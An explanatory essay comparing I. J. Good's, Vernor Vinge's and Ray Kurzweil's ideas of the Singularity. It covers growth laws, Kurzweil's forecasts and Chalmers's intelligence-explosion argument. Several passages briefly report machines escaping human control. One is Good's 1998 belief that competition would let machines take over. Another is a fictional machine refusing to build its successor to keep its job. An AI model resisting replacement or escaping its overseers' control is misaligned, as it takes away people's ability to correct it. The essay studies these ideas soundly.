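# Kurzweil's definitions of the Singularity, compared with Vinge's and Good's

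## What "singularity" meant before Kurzweil used it

The Singularity is a predicted transformation of human life by technology, which most people who use the word associate with machines more intelligent than humans. The idea owes most to I. J. Good, Vernor Vinge and Ray Kurzweil, who made different claims. Good wrote about machines that design better machines, Vinge about the arrival of minds beyond the human level, and Kurzweil about a period of technological change too fast and too deep for human life to stay as it was. A person could accept one of these claims and reject another, though writers often quote the three men as if they had described a single event.

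The main texts, in order of date:

- In 1965 Good, a British mathematician who had broken codes with Alan Turing during the war, published "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine". His phrase for what such a machine would set off was "intelligence explosion".
- In January 1983 Vinge, a mathematician and computer scientist at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, used the word "singularity" in a short opinion piece for the magazine *Omni*.
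- In 1986 he brought it into a novel, *Marooned in Realtime*.
- Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, argued the case at length for a symposium that NASA sponsored.
- Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, gave his own definition. Kurzweil is an American inventor and futurist.
- In 2005 he published the book *The Singularity Is Near*, which opens with the chapter in The Kurzweil Library's *The Six Epochs* (2005).

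In 2026 people still mix these claims. *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (Axios, 2026) defined the singularity as the moment when machines "begin accelerating their own evolution", which is close to Good's definition, and quoted Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk as saying that we are already in it. In October Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told a meeting of the International Monetary Fund that the singularity had begun, in a speech printed in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026). He described AI systems that speed up science and technology until humans find it hard to keep up, which is close to Kurzweil's definition, and then credited the forecast to Vinge. The Vinge passage he read out begins with a condition, "When greater-than-human intelligence drives progress", that Clark's own description omits.

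### An infinity and a horizon

The word comes from mathematics and physics. In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a function has no finite value. (Mathematicians also use the word for milder irregularities, such as a sharp corner in a graph, but the infinite kind is what matters here.) The usual example is 1/x. When x is 1, the result is 1. When x is 0.1, it is 10, and when x is 0.001, it is 1,000. The result grows without limit as x shrinks toward zero, and at x = 0 there is no result, because no number multiplied by zero makes 1. Everywhere else, however close to zero, the function has a finite value.

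A black hole forms when enough matter collapses into a small enough space. Under general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, the matter keeps collapsing until its density is infinite at the centre, which physicists call the singularity. Many of them take the infinity as a sign that the theory fails there. The event horizon is the boundary around the centre from which no light returns. For a black hole with the mass of the Sun, it would be a sphere about three kilometres in radius. Nothing is infinite at the horizon. Kurzweil made the same point in the 2005 chapter from The Kurzweil Library, where he wrote that the horizon has a finite size and that the forces are finite wherever anyone could measure them.

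A black hole supplies two separate images: the singularity, which is an infinity, and the horizon, which limits what an outsider can see. Vinge took his name from the first and most of his meaning from the second. Two passages in which he explains the term describe a limit on knowledge, and neither involves a quantity going to infinity. His *Omni* piece, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, describes the coming transition as being as impenetrable as "the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He told the writer Kevin Kelly more plainly, in a remark that Elon University reproduces, that the reason for the name "is that things are completely unknowable beyond that point".

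This mattered to Vinge professionally, because a science-fiction writer has to see some way ahead. He complained in *Omni* that a story set more than a century from now needs a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

The event horizon is an awkward image for people who think the Singularity has arrived. Someone who crosses a real event horizon can still see light falling in from outside, but can't send word back or avoid the centre. People outside can't see in, which was Vinge's point in using the image. When Axios writes that AI's builders increasingly believe the "event horizon is already behind us", or Clark titles his speech "Inside the Event Horizon", the image conveys only that there is no way back.

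### Growth that reaches infinity and growth that does not

Whether technological growth could produce a singularity in the mathematical sense depends on the growth law. Only some of the laws that people loosely call "explosive" produce one.

In exponential growth, a quantity grows in proportion to its own size, as in dx/dt = x. If x starts at 1, it is about 2.72 at t = 1 and about 22,000 at t = 10. It grows quickly but is finite at every t. The curve also has no special moment, because each unit of time multiplies x by the same factor of about 2.72.

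If the quantity instead grows in proportion to its own square, then dx/dt = x². The easiest way to solve this is to track 1/x rather than x. Its rate of change is −(1/x²) × dx/dt = −1, so 1/x falls steadily from 1 at t = 0 to zero at t = 1, which means that x = 1/(1 − t). The quantity is 10 at t = 0.9, 100 at t = 0.99, and undefined at t = 1. This is hyperbolic growth. It has the same form as the function 1/x, except that the singularity is at a date rather than at zero.

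The two laws end so differently because their doubling times differ. Every doubling takes 0.69 units of time under the exponential law. Under the hyperbolic law, the doubling from 1 to 2 takes half a unit and each later doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings fit within one unit.

Double exponential growth is growth whose exponent grows exponentially. A simple version, again starting at 1, is x = e^(e^t − 1). Kurzweil thought computing had grown this way. By his account, the speed that a given sum of money would buy doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by the time he was writing.

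| t | Exponential, e^t | Double exponential, e^(e^t − 1) | Hyperbolic, 1/(1 − t) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.91 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 2.46 | 4.30 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.69 | 5.43 | 100 |
| 1 | 2.72 | 5.57 | no value |
| 2 | 7.39 | 595 | growth already over |
| 3 | 20.1 | about 194 million | growth already over |

The double exponential grows extremely large but stays finite at every date. It is easy to confuse with the hyperbola because doubling times shrink in both. In hyperbolic growth, the doubling time halves with every doubling, so the quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. The doubling time in double exponential growth roughly halves over each fixed period of years, so it never reaches zero. Kurzweil's headline figure fits the double exponential pattern. He wrote in 2001 that the time between paradigm shifts, meaning fundamental changes of technical approach, was halving about every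 decade. At that rate, the interval after a century is about a thousandth of what it was, but not zero. He wrote in both the essay and the book that mathematically "there is no discontinuity, no rupture, and the growth rates remain finite".

Hyperbolic curves do turn up in real data. In 1960 the physicist Heinz von Foerster and two colleagues fitted one to the past growth of world population, and it reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. That date has now passed, with a little over eight billion people alive. Population growth had stopped following the curve decades earlier. Such equations usually stop fitting the data well before the date at which they reach infinity.

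### What Ulam wrote about von Neumann

Kurzweil and Vinge both trace the historical use of the word to the mathematician John von Neumann, but the wording comes from Stanislaw Ulam, a fellow mathematician and friend of 25 years. After von Neumann died in February 1957, the American Mathematical Society asked Ulam for a tribute. *John von Neumann* (Ulam, 1958) mentions a conversation about "the ever accelerating progress of technology" and "changes in the mode of human life". Ulam wrote that these made humanity seem to be nearing "some essential singularity in the history of the race", beyond which human affairs could not continue in the form we know.

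That is one sentence in a long memoir, and Ulam never returns to it. He does not date the conversation or mention machines or intelligence. Just before it, he reports von Neumann's remark that humanity's interests may change and scientific curiosity may cease. He puts that remark in quotation marks but gives the singularity sentence as his own summary, so either man could have chosen the word "singularity".

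The letters of Oppenheimer and Ulam (1958) show that Ulam sent a draft on 30 December 1957 to Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the institute in Princeton where von Neumann had worked. The draft already contained the sentence about the singularity, worded as Ulam later printed it. Ulam warned that the draft was "written in haste", but Oppenheimer replied that he would not change a word. Ulam later revised other passages but not this one.

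Both mathematicians would have known that "essential singularity" is also a technical term. The size of 1/x grows without bound as x approaches zero, but a function approaching an essential singularity has no single limit, finite or infinite. The textbook example is e^(1/x), which goes to infinity as x approaches zero from the positive side and to zero from the negative side. Over the complex numbers, it takes every value except zero within any distance of the point, however small.

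If Ulam meant "essential singularity" in its strict mathematical sense, he was describing a point where extrapolation breaks down completely, which is closer to Vinge's idea than to Kurzweil's. The next page of the memoir gives this reading slight support. Ulam writes there that von Neumann's knowledge of history shaped his forecasts by "a sort of analytic continuation", a method for extending a function beyond the region where it is known, which cannot pass through a singularity. But Ulam may have used "essential" only to mean "fundamental", and a mathematician's choice of words is weak evidence for a theory of history.

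Kurzweil quoted the sentence in 2001 and again in 2005. Both times he introduced it as something von Neumann "was quoted as saying", without naming Ulam alongside it, and replaced Ulam's words about changes in the mode of human life with an ellipsis. The omission leaves technology as the only thing changing. In the chapter from The Kurzweil Library, he wrote that von Neumann makes "two important observations here: acceleration and singularity". Kurzweil explains acceleration as exponential human progress, and singularity as exponential growth starting out almost unnoticeably and then turning explosive. But Ulam's sentence doesn't specify any growth law, and an exponential curve is a poor model for a singularity, as the table shows. Later in the chapter, Kurzweil calls Ulam's summary "John von Neumann's statement" and describes it as the first reference to the Singularity as an event that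 could rupture human history.

Vinge handled the source more carefully. In his 1993 paper he quoted Ulam's sentence in full and wrote that Ulam had "paraphrased" von Neumann. He added that it appeared von Neumann "is still thinking of normal progress, not the creation of superhuman intellect". (A revised text, Vinge (1993), in *Technological Singularity*, omits "still".) But he slipped in writing that von Neumann "even uses the term singularity", which a paraphrase cannot establish.

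Vinge discussed von Neumann's idea again in a 2001 interview with the magazine *Locus*, which the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction also quotes. He said it was "not quite the same thing" as his own, though both men thought that the situation would become unknowable. Vinge was reading his own view into Ulam's text here. Ulam wrote that human affairs could not continue as we know them, but he didn't mention what anyone could or could not know.

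In the interview, Vinge says he first used "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and looked for precursors about ten years later, when NASA asked him for a talk. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists the *Omni* piece as his "first in-print fling at the Singularity", and the dictionary has no earlier example of this use. So Vinge seems to have adopted Ulam's sentence as a precursor after he was already using the term, rather than taking the term from it, although he could have read it earlier and forgotten.

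Other people had begun to drop Vinge's insistence on superhuman minds before he wrote the 1993 paper. The dictionary's next example comes from a story by M. Stiegler in the April 1989 issue of *Analog*. Stiegler credits the idea to "Vernor and Vinge", as if they were two people, and explains the Singularity as a time when technology changes so fast that the effort to keep up overwhelms us. So a definition based on the pace of change, credited to Vinge, was in print twelve years before Kurzweil's essay.

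## Kurzweil: a period of very rapid technological change

Kurzweil has defined the Singularity several times, and his two best-known definitions are from 2001 and 2005. The 2001 essay defines it as change in technology that is fast and deep enough to amount to "a rupture in the fabric of human history". The 2005 chapter from The Kurzweil Library calls it "a future period during which the pace of technological change will be so rapid", and its impact so deep, that life will be "irreversibly transformed".

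The first wording was originally used to promote the book that contains the second. The essay went online on 7 March 2001, according to the publisher's page for a reprint by Kurzweil. But on 24 February, Molloy (2001), in *Re: Kurzweil's new Singularity/AI page*, had already copied to a mailing list a "book précis" of *The Singularity Is Near* that contains the same definition.

Kurzweil's 2001 definition describes a rupture in history, which implies a break between before and after. His 2005 definition describes a period that people live through, in which human life changes. Neither sets a threshold for how fast or deep the change must be, and neither mentions machine intelligence. The steam engine also transformed human life irreversibly, so the 2005 definition relies on the pace of change to exclude the Industrial Revolution. In the same chapter as the 2005 definition, Kurzweil also calls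 the Singularity "a transforming event".

A year later, in *Reinventing humanity*, an article for *The Futurist*, Kurzweil (2006) still defined the Singularity as a period, but wrote that "human existence on this planet will be irreversibly altered". In the next sentence he says that people will combine their brain power with computer power, so he had already placed merging with machines close to the definition.

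People who quote the 2001 sentence alone leave out the passage just before it, where Kurzweil imagines a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent and a thousand times faster than today's. They improve their own minds until they are a million times faster, and an hour brings a century of progress. (A million hours is about 114 years, so speed alone accounts for this.) He then writes, "This, then, is the Singularity." In context, the rapid change comes from minds far beyond ours, which puts him nearer to Vinge than the definition alone suggests.

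His qualification of "rupture" is also lost. In both texts he denies any mathematical rupture, and in the 2005 chapter he says only that the changes will "appear to rupture the fabric of human history". He adds that this is how it will look to "unenhanced biological humanity". People who had upgraded their minds would presumably see fast but continuous progress.

### The law of accelerating returns

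Kurzweil's reason for expecting such a period is the law of accelerating returns. As he set it out in 2001, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Each stage of an evolutionary process produces better methods, which the next stage uses. Engineers design new computers with the help of existing ones, for example.
2. The rate of progress therefore rises exponentially, and so do the "returns", such as speed and value for money.
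3. As a technology becomes better value, people put more resources into it. This adds a second level of exponential growth, because the growth rate itself now grows.
4. Any single approach eventually runs out, and its growth flattens into an S-curve. People then switch to a new approach, and the overall trend continues.

Kurzweil treats biological evolution as an earlier part of the same process, which technology took over once a species could make tools that make better tools.

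The argument depends mostly on step 4. Kurzweil counted five approaches to computing, from electromechanical calculators to integrated circuits, and predicted that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would end by 2019. He expected three-dimensional circuits to take over. His evidence was that engineers had already switched approaches four times. This is decent evidence for a fifth switch, but the law explains only why people would look for a successor, not why one would always exist.

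### Checking the arithmetic

Kurzweil wrote that the rate of progress was doubling every decade, so people would see a century of progress, at the year-2000 rate, in only 25 years. The figure is exact if each whole decade is counted at the rate reached by its end. The first decade then provides 20 years of progress, the second provides 40, and the first five years of the third, at eight times the original rate, provide the remaining 40.

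But if the rate doubles smoothly every decade, rather than jumping to its closing value on the first day, T years yield 14.4 × (2^(T/10) − 1) years of progress, where 14.4 is 10 divided by the natural logarithm of 2. That reaches 100 when T is about 30. The same correction reduces Kurzweil's 20,000 years of progress in the twenty-first century to about 14,800. He said "on the order of", so this is a minor error.

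In the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil wrote that twenty years' worth of progress would take fourteen years, and another twenty years' worth only seven. These figures are close to the 12.5 and 6.6 years, approximately, that smooth doubling gives. Bess, in *Appendix L*, interprets the pattern as one in which the times keep halving. If they did, the sum 14 + 7 + 3.5 and so on would come to 28 years, and progress would grow hyperbolically, becoming infinite in 2028. Under Kurzweil's actual rule, the third step takes 4.5 years rather than 3.5, and progress never becomes infinite.

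If the rate of technological change doubles every decade, technology in 2045 would change about 23 times as fast as it did in 2000. At that rate of doubling, scientists wouldn't make a century of progress in an hour until about 2197. Kurzweil would answer that the acceleration is itself accelerating, and he did calculate this for computing.

### The model of computing

The 2001 model starts with two quantities. V is the computing speed that a fixed sum of money buys, and W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V = C1·W, where C1 is a constant, and that knowledge accumulates in proportion to V, so dW/dt = C2·V. Putting these together gives dW/dt = C1·C2·W, which is ordinary exponential growth. (His version adds up knowledge from zero, which strictly means that it stays at zero, so the model needs some knowledge to start with.)

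He then adds spending on computers, N, which grows exponentially, and assumes that knowledge accumulates in proportion to N times V. The growth rate of W is now C1·C2·N, which also grows exponentially. The solution is a true double exponential, W = W₀·e^((a/n)(e^(nt) − 1)), where W₀ is the starting knowledge, a is its initial growth rate and n is the growth rate of spending.

Kurzweil printed a different solution, V = Ca·(Cb^(Cc·t))^(Cd·t), and called it a double exponential. It is not one, because raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, which reduces the formula to Ca·Cb^(Cc·Cd·t²). Its growth rate rises by the same amount every year, whereas the growth rate of a double exponential rises by the same percentage. The printed solution therefore doesn't support his claim, although his equation does.

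The slip did no damage to his forecasts, because he made those with a separate curve fitted to twentieth-century machines:

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11)

| Year | Calculations per second per $1,000 | Doubling time at that date |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 10^−5 | 4.1 years |
| 1950 | about 1 | 2.2 years |
| 2000 | 10^9.4 | 14 months |
| 2023 | 10^16.0 | 11 months |
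| 2045 | 10^24.4 | 8 months |
| 2100 | 10^58.4 | 4 months |

Nothing in the curve marks 2045. The growth rate rises by about 1.2% in that year, as it does in every other year.

Kurzweil's later figures show slower growth than the 2001 curve implies. *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024) reports that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as in 2005, after inflation, on a chart that ends in 2023. The 2001 curve implies an increase of roughly 220,000 times between those years, about twenty times the reported figure. The reported growth amounts to a doubling every 16 months, a figure Kurzweil also gives, while the curve implies doubling times that fell from about 14 months to 11.

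So exponential growth continued, which many people had doubted, but the extra acceleration did not occur. Kurzweil's description of the data has changed to match. In 2001 he stressed that the trend curved upward even on a logarithmic chart, where plain exponential growth is a straight line. In 2024 he described it as "a roughly straight line", although the newer chart starts in 1939, leaving out the slower early decades.

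### Why 2045 and not 2029

Kurzweil has predicted since 1999 that a machine will pass a Turing test by 2029, meaning that people conversing with it by text could not tell it from a human. He regards this as human-level intelligence, but he puts the Singularity sixteen years later, in 2045.

Kurzweil dates the Singularity to 2045. He explains why in chapter 3 of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), under the heading "Setting a Date for the Singularity". AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* also sets out the main steps. By the early 2030s, he calculates, $1,000 will buy about 10^17 calculations per second. If the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing, each year's new machines will add at least 10^26 calculations per second, his estimate for all living human brains together. He does not count this as the Singularity, because human intelligence will not yet have expanded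 profoundly enough. He chose 2045 because he expects $1,000 to buy 10^26 calculations per second by the mid-2040s, which would give a year's production a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

The date therefore depends on the choice of a billion, and nothing in the calculation justifies that choice. Near 2045, his 2001 curve rises a thousandfold in about seven years, so a threshold of a million would move the Singularity to about 2038, and a threshold of a trillion to the early 2050s. The calculation also measures only hardware, which Kurzweil had called "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human levels of ability. The 2029 forecast is supposed to cover the software.

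Treating the Singularity as a period also complicates its date. Kurzweil divides the history of the universe into six epochs, the fifth of which is the merger of human intelligence with technology. In the 2005 chapter he wrote that the Singularity "will begin with the fifth epoch", and in 2024 he wrote that passing the Turing test will bring us to that epoch. Together, these statements suggest that the period starts around 2029, while 2045 remains the date of the large expansion of intelligence.

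### Merging with machines

By 2024 Kurzweil had come to define the Singularity as people merging with AI. In *The Singularity is Nearer*, subtitled *When We Merge with AI*, he predicts that people will extend their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", giving themselves millions of times the computing power that biology provided. He continues, "This event is what I mean by the Singularity." He still includes rapid technological change, but as the cause of the merger. He adds that the term is a metaphor and that rates of change won't become infinite.

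Others still explain the term "Singularity" as a reference to infinity. The chapter *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) traces the name to a function that has "shot off toward infinity" and applies the idea to the rate of progress. But it also quotes Kurzweil's forecast of a finite increase, that by 2045 people will have become a billion times more intelligent by "merging with the intelligence we have created".

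The change of definition matters if machines far surpass humans but nobody connects a brain to them. Technology could then change fast enough to satisfy Kurzweil's 2001 and 2005 definitions, but the event he described in 2024 would not have happened.

Kurzweil's account of how humans will merge with machines has changed less than his definition of the Singularity. In 2005 and 2006, he expected blood-cell-sized robots called nanobots to enter the brain through its capillaries around 2030 and link neurons to computers. In his 2024 book, he expects people to connect the upper layers of the neocortex, the outer part of the brain, to the cloud during the 2030s. In both versions, the machine part of a person's intelligence soon dominates because the biological part has a fixed capacity. If the two parts were equal in some year and the machine part then doubled annually, biology would supply about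 a thousandth of the total ten years later.

Kurzweil nevertheless insists that the civilisation will remain human. One reason is that people will have built the machines, partly by copying the brain. He also thinks that we already live in a "human-machine civilization", so the merger continues something that began long ago. And he defines humanity by its drive to push its "physical and mental reach" past existing limits, a drive that a merged mind would still have.

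The argument from descent would also make a civilisation of machines that pushed humans aside human, since those machines would have the same ancestry. Defining humanity by its urge to exceed limits has a similar problem, since a machine with no biological part could have that urge. Kurzweil himself seems to have seen some difficulty here. In the *Futurist* article, he argued that nonbiological intelligence should count as human, but also conceded that "we will indeed become more 'machine' than 'human.'"

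He is more reassuring about people who refuse to merge. In 2005 he wrote that the new intelligences will look to them like "devoted servants", and that looking after these people will take only a trivial share of the available power. The growth curves don't support this, because they describe how much intelligence there will be, not what goals it will have.

### The knee and the milestone charts

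In the 2005 chapter, Kurzweil wrote that technology was reaching the "knee of the curve", where an exponential trend becomes noticeable and soon turns explosive. *singularity is near* (2005), a blog post by the programmer amitp from the month the book came out, objected that exponential curves have no knees. A plot of 2^t from 0 to 10 seems to bend upward at about 7 or 8. Extending the plot to 20 and rescaling the vertical axis to fit moves the bend to about 17 or 18, and the curve around 7 or 8 then looks flat.

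Every generation on an exponential curve can say that the steep part is beginning in its own time, as Kurzweil's own writing illustrates. In 2005 he said the knee of the curve was just beginning, and in 2024 he wrote that "in the early 2020s we entered the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve".

The physicist Theodore Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, agrees that the knee of the curve moves with the scale of the graph, but suggests, more charitably, that it could mean the point at which growth begins to affect society seriously. This is reasonable, though people have to choose the threshold, because the shape of the curve doesn't determine it. Kurzweil chooses one in his 2045 calculation by comparing computers with brains, which makes the calculation a better basis for a date than the steepness of a graph.

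The milestone charts have a related problem. For each major event in the history of life and technology, Kurzweil plotted how long ago it happened against the time to the next event, on logarithmic scales. The points fall near a straight line, from the two billion years between the origin of life and complex cells to the 14 years between the personal computer and the World Wide Web. At both ends of the line, the next event comes roughly halfway between the last one and the present. If that pattern held throughout, the growth would be hyperbolic rather than exponential, as the chart is supposed to show, and the number of milestones would grow without limit as the date the chart was drawn approached.

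Kevin Kelly made much the same complaint in 2006 in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, which he reposted twenty years later. He describes how the journalist Kevin Drum extended Kurzweil's line to the present and found the Singularity happening now. Kelly argues that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and found it happening then.

A likely explanation is that people remember recent events in more detail and so list more of them. Kurzweil tried to rule out personal bias by combining fifteen lists, from sources such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and Carl Sagan. But combining lists doesn't remove a bias that all the compilers share, and these compilers all looked back from roughly the same time.

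Kurzweil (2006) replied to Kelly that May in *Response to 'The Singularity Is Always Near'*, writing that the metaphor refers "not to a point of infinity" but to the event horizon of a black hole. This answers the charge that he expects infinite growth, which he had never claimed. It helps less with the charts, because a horizon has a specific location, which cannot be found from a curve that looks the same from every point.

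Modis's criticism is especially interesting because Kurzweil used his work. Two of the fifteen lists were Modis's, and he had grouped the events into the 28 "canonical milestones" that the book also charts. Modis thinks that all such growth follows S-curves. An S-curve looks exponential early on, but when it reaches 13% of its ceiling, the matching exponential is already 15% above it. From examples such as American oil production, Modis concluded that a process at its "knee" has at most a fourteenfold increase left. According to Modis, Kurzweil replies that the ceilings are real but will come after the Singularity. Kurzweil also says that new S-curves replace the smaller ones of single technologies, but Modis objects that a chain of S-curves itself follows a larger S-curve.

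Kurzweil has clearly been more accurate than Modis about computing. The 11,200-fold increase since 2005 is about 800 times what Modis's limit allowed. There may well be a larger S-curve, but Modis's method set the ceiling far too low.

Modis did better on the milestones. In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, he notes that an exponential trend predicted major milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, but he sees none. The S-curve predicts the next at around 2033, possibly a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. The absence of the predicted milestones counts against the exponential trend, but only moderately, because what qualifies as a milestone is a matter of judgment. A list compiled in 2050 might include deep learning or CRISPR gene editing, which both took off in the early 2010s.

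## Good and Vinge: machines that design machines, and minds beyond the human

Kurzweil argued from trends. Good, who had no trend to extrapolate, defined a kind of machine and reasoned from the definition. His argument takes up one paragraph of a long paper that is mostly about how such a machine might store meanings and recall facts.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, began with the sentence "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." His argument about what would follow has five steps:

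1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever".
2. Designing machines is one of those activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design even better machines.
4. There would then "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion", which would leave human intelligence far behind.
5. The first ultraintelligent machine is therefore the last invention that people need ever make, provided that it is docile enough.

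Step 3 is less obvious than it looks, because a machine that by definition designs better than any person might still be unable to design anything better than itself. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) argued that a machine that designs better than people can produce something better than the best machine people could design. If people designed the first machine, it can therefore design something better than itself. A small gap remains, because Good compared the machine with individuals, but teams usually design machines, and a machine could be better than any one engineer without being better than a thousand working together.

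The argument also starts well above the human level. Good cited B. V. Bowden's remark on British television in 1962 that nobody needs a machine with a man's intelligence, since it is easier to make people in the usual way. Good answered, without giving a calculation, that if engineers could build such a machine, they could probably get ultraintelligence for double the cost. He also considered a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it doesn't want to lose its job. He answered that the machine could improve itself gradually, by acquiring new equipment, until nobody would recognise it.

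Good had been considering this idea for years before 1965. In *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata*, an IBM report based on a lecture he gave in December 1958, Good (1959) wrote that once a machine was good enough, people could set it to designing a better one, and an "explosion" would clearly occur. (Perceptrons were early artificial neural networks.) In 1965 he cited this report for the idea, along with a book review he had published in 1951.

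### The missing premise

Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. A machine that can design a slightly better machine starts an explosion only if each improvement makes the next one about as easy or easier. If the problems get harder faster than the designers get better, the improvements dwindle.

Chalmers made this premise explicit. He uses "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. His version of the argument has three premises:

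- There will be AI before long, meaning within centuries.
- If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after, meaning within decades.
- If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

Each premise holds only if no disaster, lack of interest, deliberate ban or other obstacle stops intelligent systems from using their abilities.

He supports the first premise partly by pointing to evolution, which produced human intelligence without foresight. The second premise depends on how people build the AI. Biological reproduction already creates human-level intelligence, but nobody can easily extend it to make geniuses, whereas programmers can usually improve a learning algorithm.

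The third premise is Good's. Chalmers imagines a chain of machines, each building a successor more intelligent than itself by at least some fixed amount. The chain continues only if greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. Chalmers calls this the "proportionality thesis" and considers it the most crucial assumption in the argument.

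He suggests several ways it could fail. Intelligence may have an upper limit, or more intelligent systems may not be better designers. Returns may also diminish, so that a 10% gain in intelligence leads to a gain of only 5% in the next generation, then 2.5%, and so on. In that case the machines would keep improving forever, but their compounded gains would never exceed about 21% over the intelligence of the machine that started the chain.

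Chalmers replies that the thesis has to hold only long enough to reach AI++, perhaps for a hundred steps. It also doesn't have to concern "intelligence", which people may be unable to measure on a single scale. It could concern any ability that helps to create more of itself, and he suggests programming. Other abilities would then explode only if they rise along with that ability, which he finds more plausible for doing science than for being happy.

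This is a reasonable defence, but people still have to test the thesis against evidence, because Good's definition can't establish it.

The time each design takes matters as much as the size of the gain. Chalmers gives an example, not found in Good, from the AI researchers Ray Solomonoff and Eliezer Yudkowsky. Suppose that computing speed doubles with every two years of work by the designers. Once the designers are programs running on these computers, they work faster after each doubling. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. Since 2 + 1 + ½ + … = 4, infinitely many doublings would fit into four years.

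The table compares this with two other cases. In all three, the first design takes two years and each machine is twice as capable as the one before.

| Generations completed | Capability (start = 1) | Years, if design times halve | Years, if they stay equal | Years, if they double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 8 | 3.5 | 6 | 14 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.875 | 10 | 62 |
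| 10 | 1,024 | 3.996 | 20 | 2,046 |

If design times halve, growth is hyperbolic and would reach infinity after four years. If they stay equal, growth is exponential. If they double, capability grows only linearly, although each machine is still twice as good as its predecessor. Good did not specify how large the gains would be or how long they would take, so his argument fits any of the three cases. He never predicted that anything would become infinite. Chalmers accepts that physics rules out the infinite case, but thinks human brains are unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits.

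### What people leave out when they quote Good

Good defined a machine rather than an event, though people often credit him with the idea of the Singularity, as in History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, an excerpt from his book *Our Final Invention*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat says Good never used the term "singularity". Barrat still lists Good's paragraph as the first of three definitions of the Singularity.

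Many people also cut the paragraph short. Good wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need to make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". History of Information and Chalmers both end the quotation before this condition. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, ends it there too in its *Intelligence Explosion FAQ*, as does Kurzweil in an epigraph to *The Singularity Is Near*. Vinge kept the condition when he quoted the passage in 1993.

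The intelligence explosion doesn't depend on docility, since a disobedient machine could also design better machines. The condition applies to the claim that people could then stop inventing. If the machine weren't docile, they would still need to invent a way to control it. Leaving out the condition makes Good's warning sound like a promise. Good was partly to blame for the omission, because he left the condition out himself when he repeated the claim in his conclusions.

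The condition is also odd, because people would have to rely on the machine to tell them how to control it. In the 1959 report, Good had thought that the outcome could be a utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving people. That is more practical, because designers can at least try to do it in advance.

Good later became more pessimistic. In 1998 he wrote a short autobiography, in the third person, for an award from the IEEE Computer Society. Barrat obtained a copy from Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton. In the autobiography, Good quoted his opening sentence about the survival of man and said he now suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

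Barrat calls this a U-turn, which overstates the change. In 1965 Good had put the value of an ultraintelligent machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth of the economist John Maynard Keynes to the world, but he added that "the sign is uncertain" and that the human race might become redundant. By 1998 he had changed his mind only about which outcome was more likely.

### Vinge: the arrival of greater minds

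In a January 1983 *Omni* piece quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction, Vinge wrote, "We will soon create intelligences greater than our own." When this happens, he wrote, history will have reached "a kind of singularity", and the world will "pass far beyond our understanding". In his 2001 *Locus* interview, he explained why greater intelligences would have this effect, saying that the future would be in some sense unknowable because "the creative impetus would not be from us".

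The 1993 paper has the same structure. Vinge begins with the acceleration of technology, as Kurzweil later did, but he gives the "precise cause" of the coming change as the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He lists four routes to it:

- Computers become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with their users, "wake up" as a superhuman entity.
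- The connection between a person and a computer becomes so close that the person counts as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists find ways to improve the human intellect.

Good's argument covers only the first route. He expected people working very closely with machines to achieve the best intellectual feats until an ultraintelligent machine existed. Vinge thought such a partnership could itself bring about the Singularity if it became close enough. He called this route intelligence amplification and thought it was probably much easier than building an AI from nothing, because evolution had already solved the hardest problems in the human brain. He suggested that chess tournaments admit teams of humans and computers, to find out how much a person could add to a good program. He had hoped that amplification would also be safer, but worried that enhancing individuals would create "a rather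 sinister elite".

Vinge expected runaway progress whichever route came first. Greater intelligence would speed up progress, including the creation of still greater intelligence in less time. He argued by analogy with evolution. Animals adapt through natural selection, as some live and others die, while people can imagine what would happen and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. Vinge thought that minds able to simulate outcomes at much higher speeds would be as different from us as we are from other animals.

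The analogy makes one large jump in speed plausible but doesn't show that further jumps would follow, so Vinge also relies on the premise missing from Good's argument. Vinge wrote only that "there seems no reason" why the process would not continue. He also called the runaway "exponential", although gains of equal size at ever-shorter intervals would produce faster-than-exponential growth.

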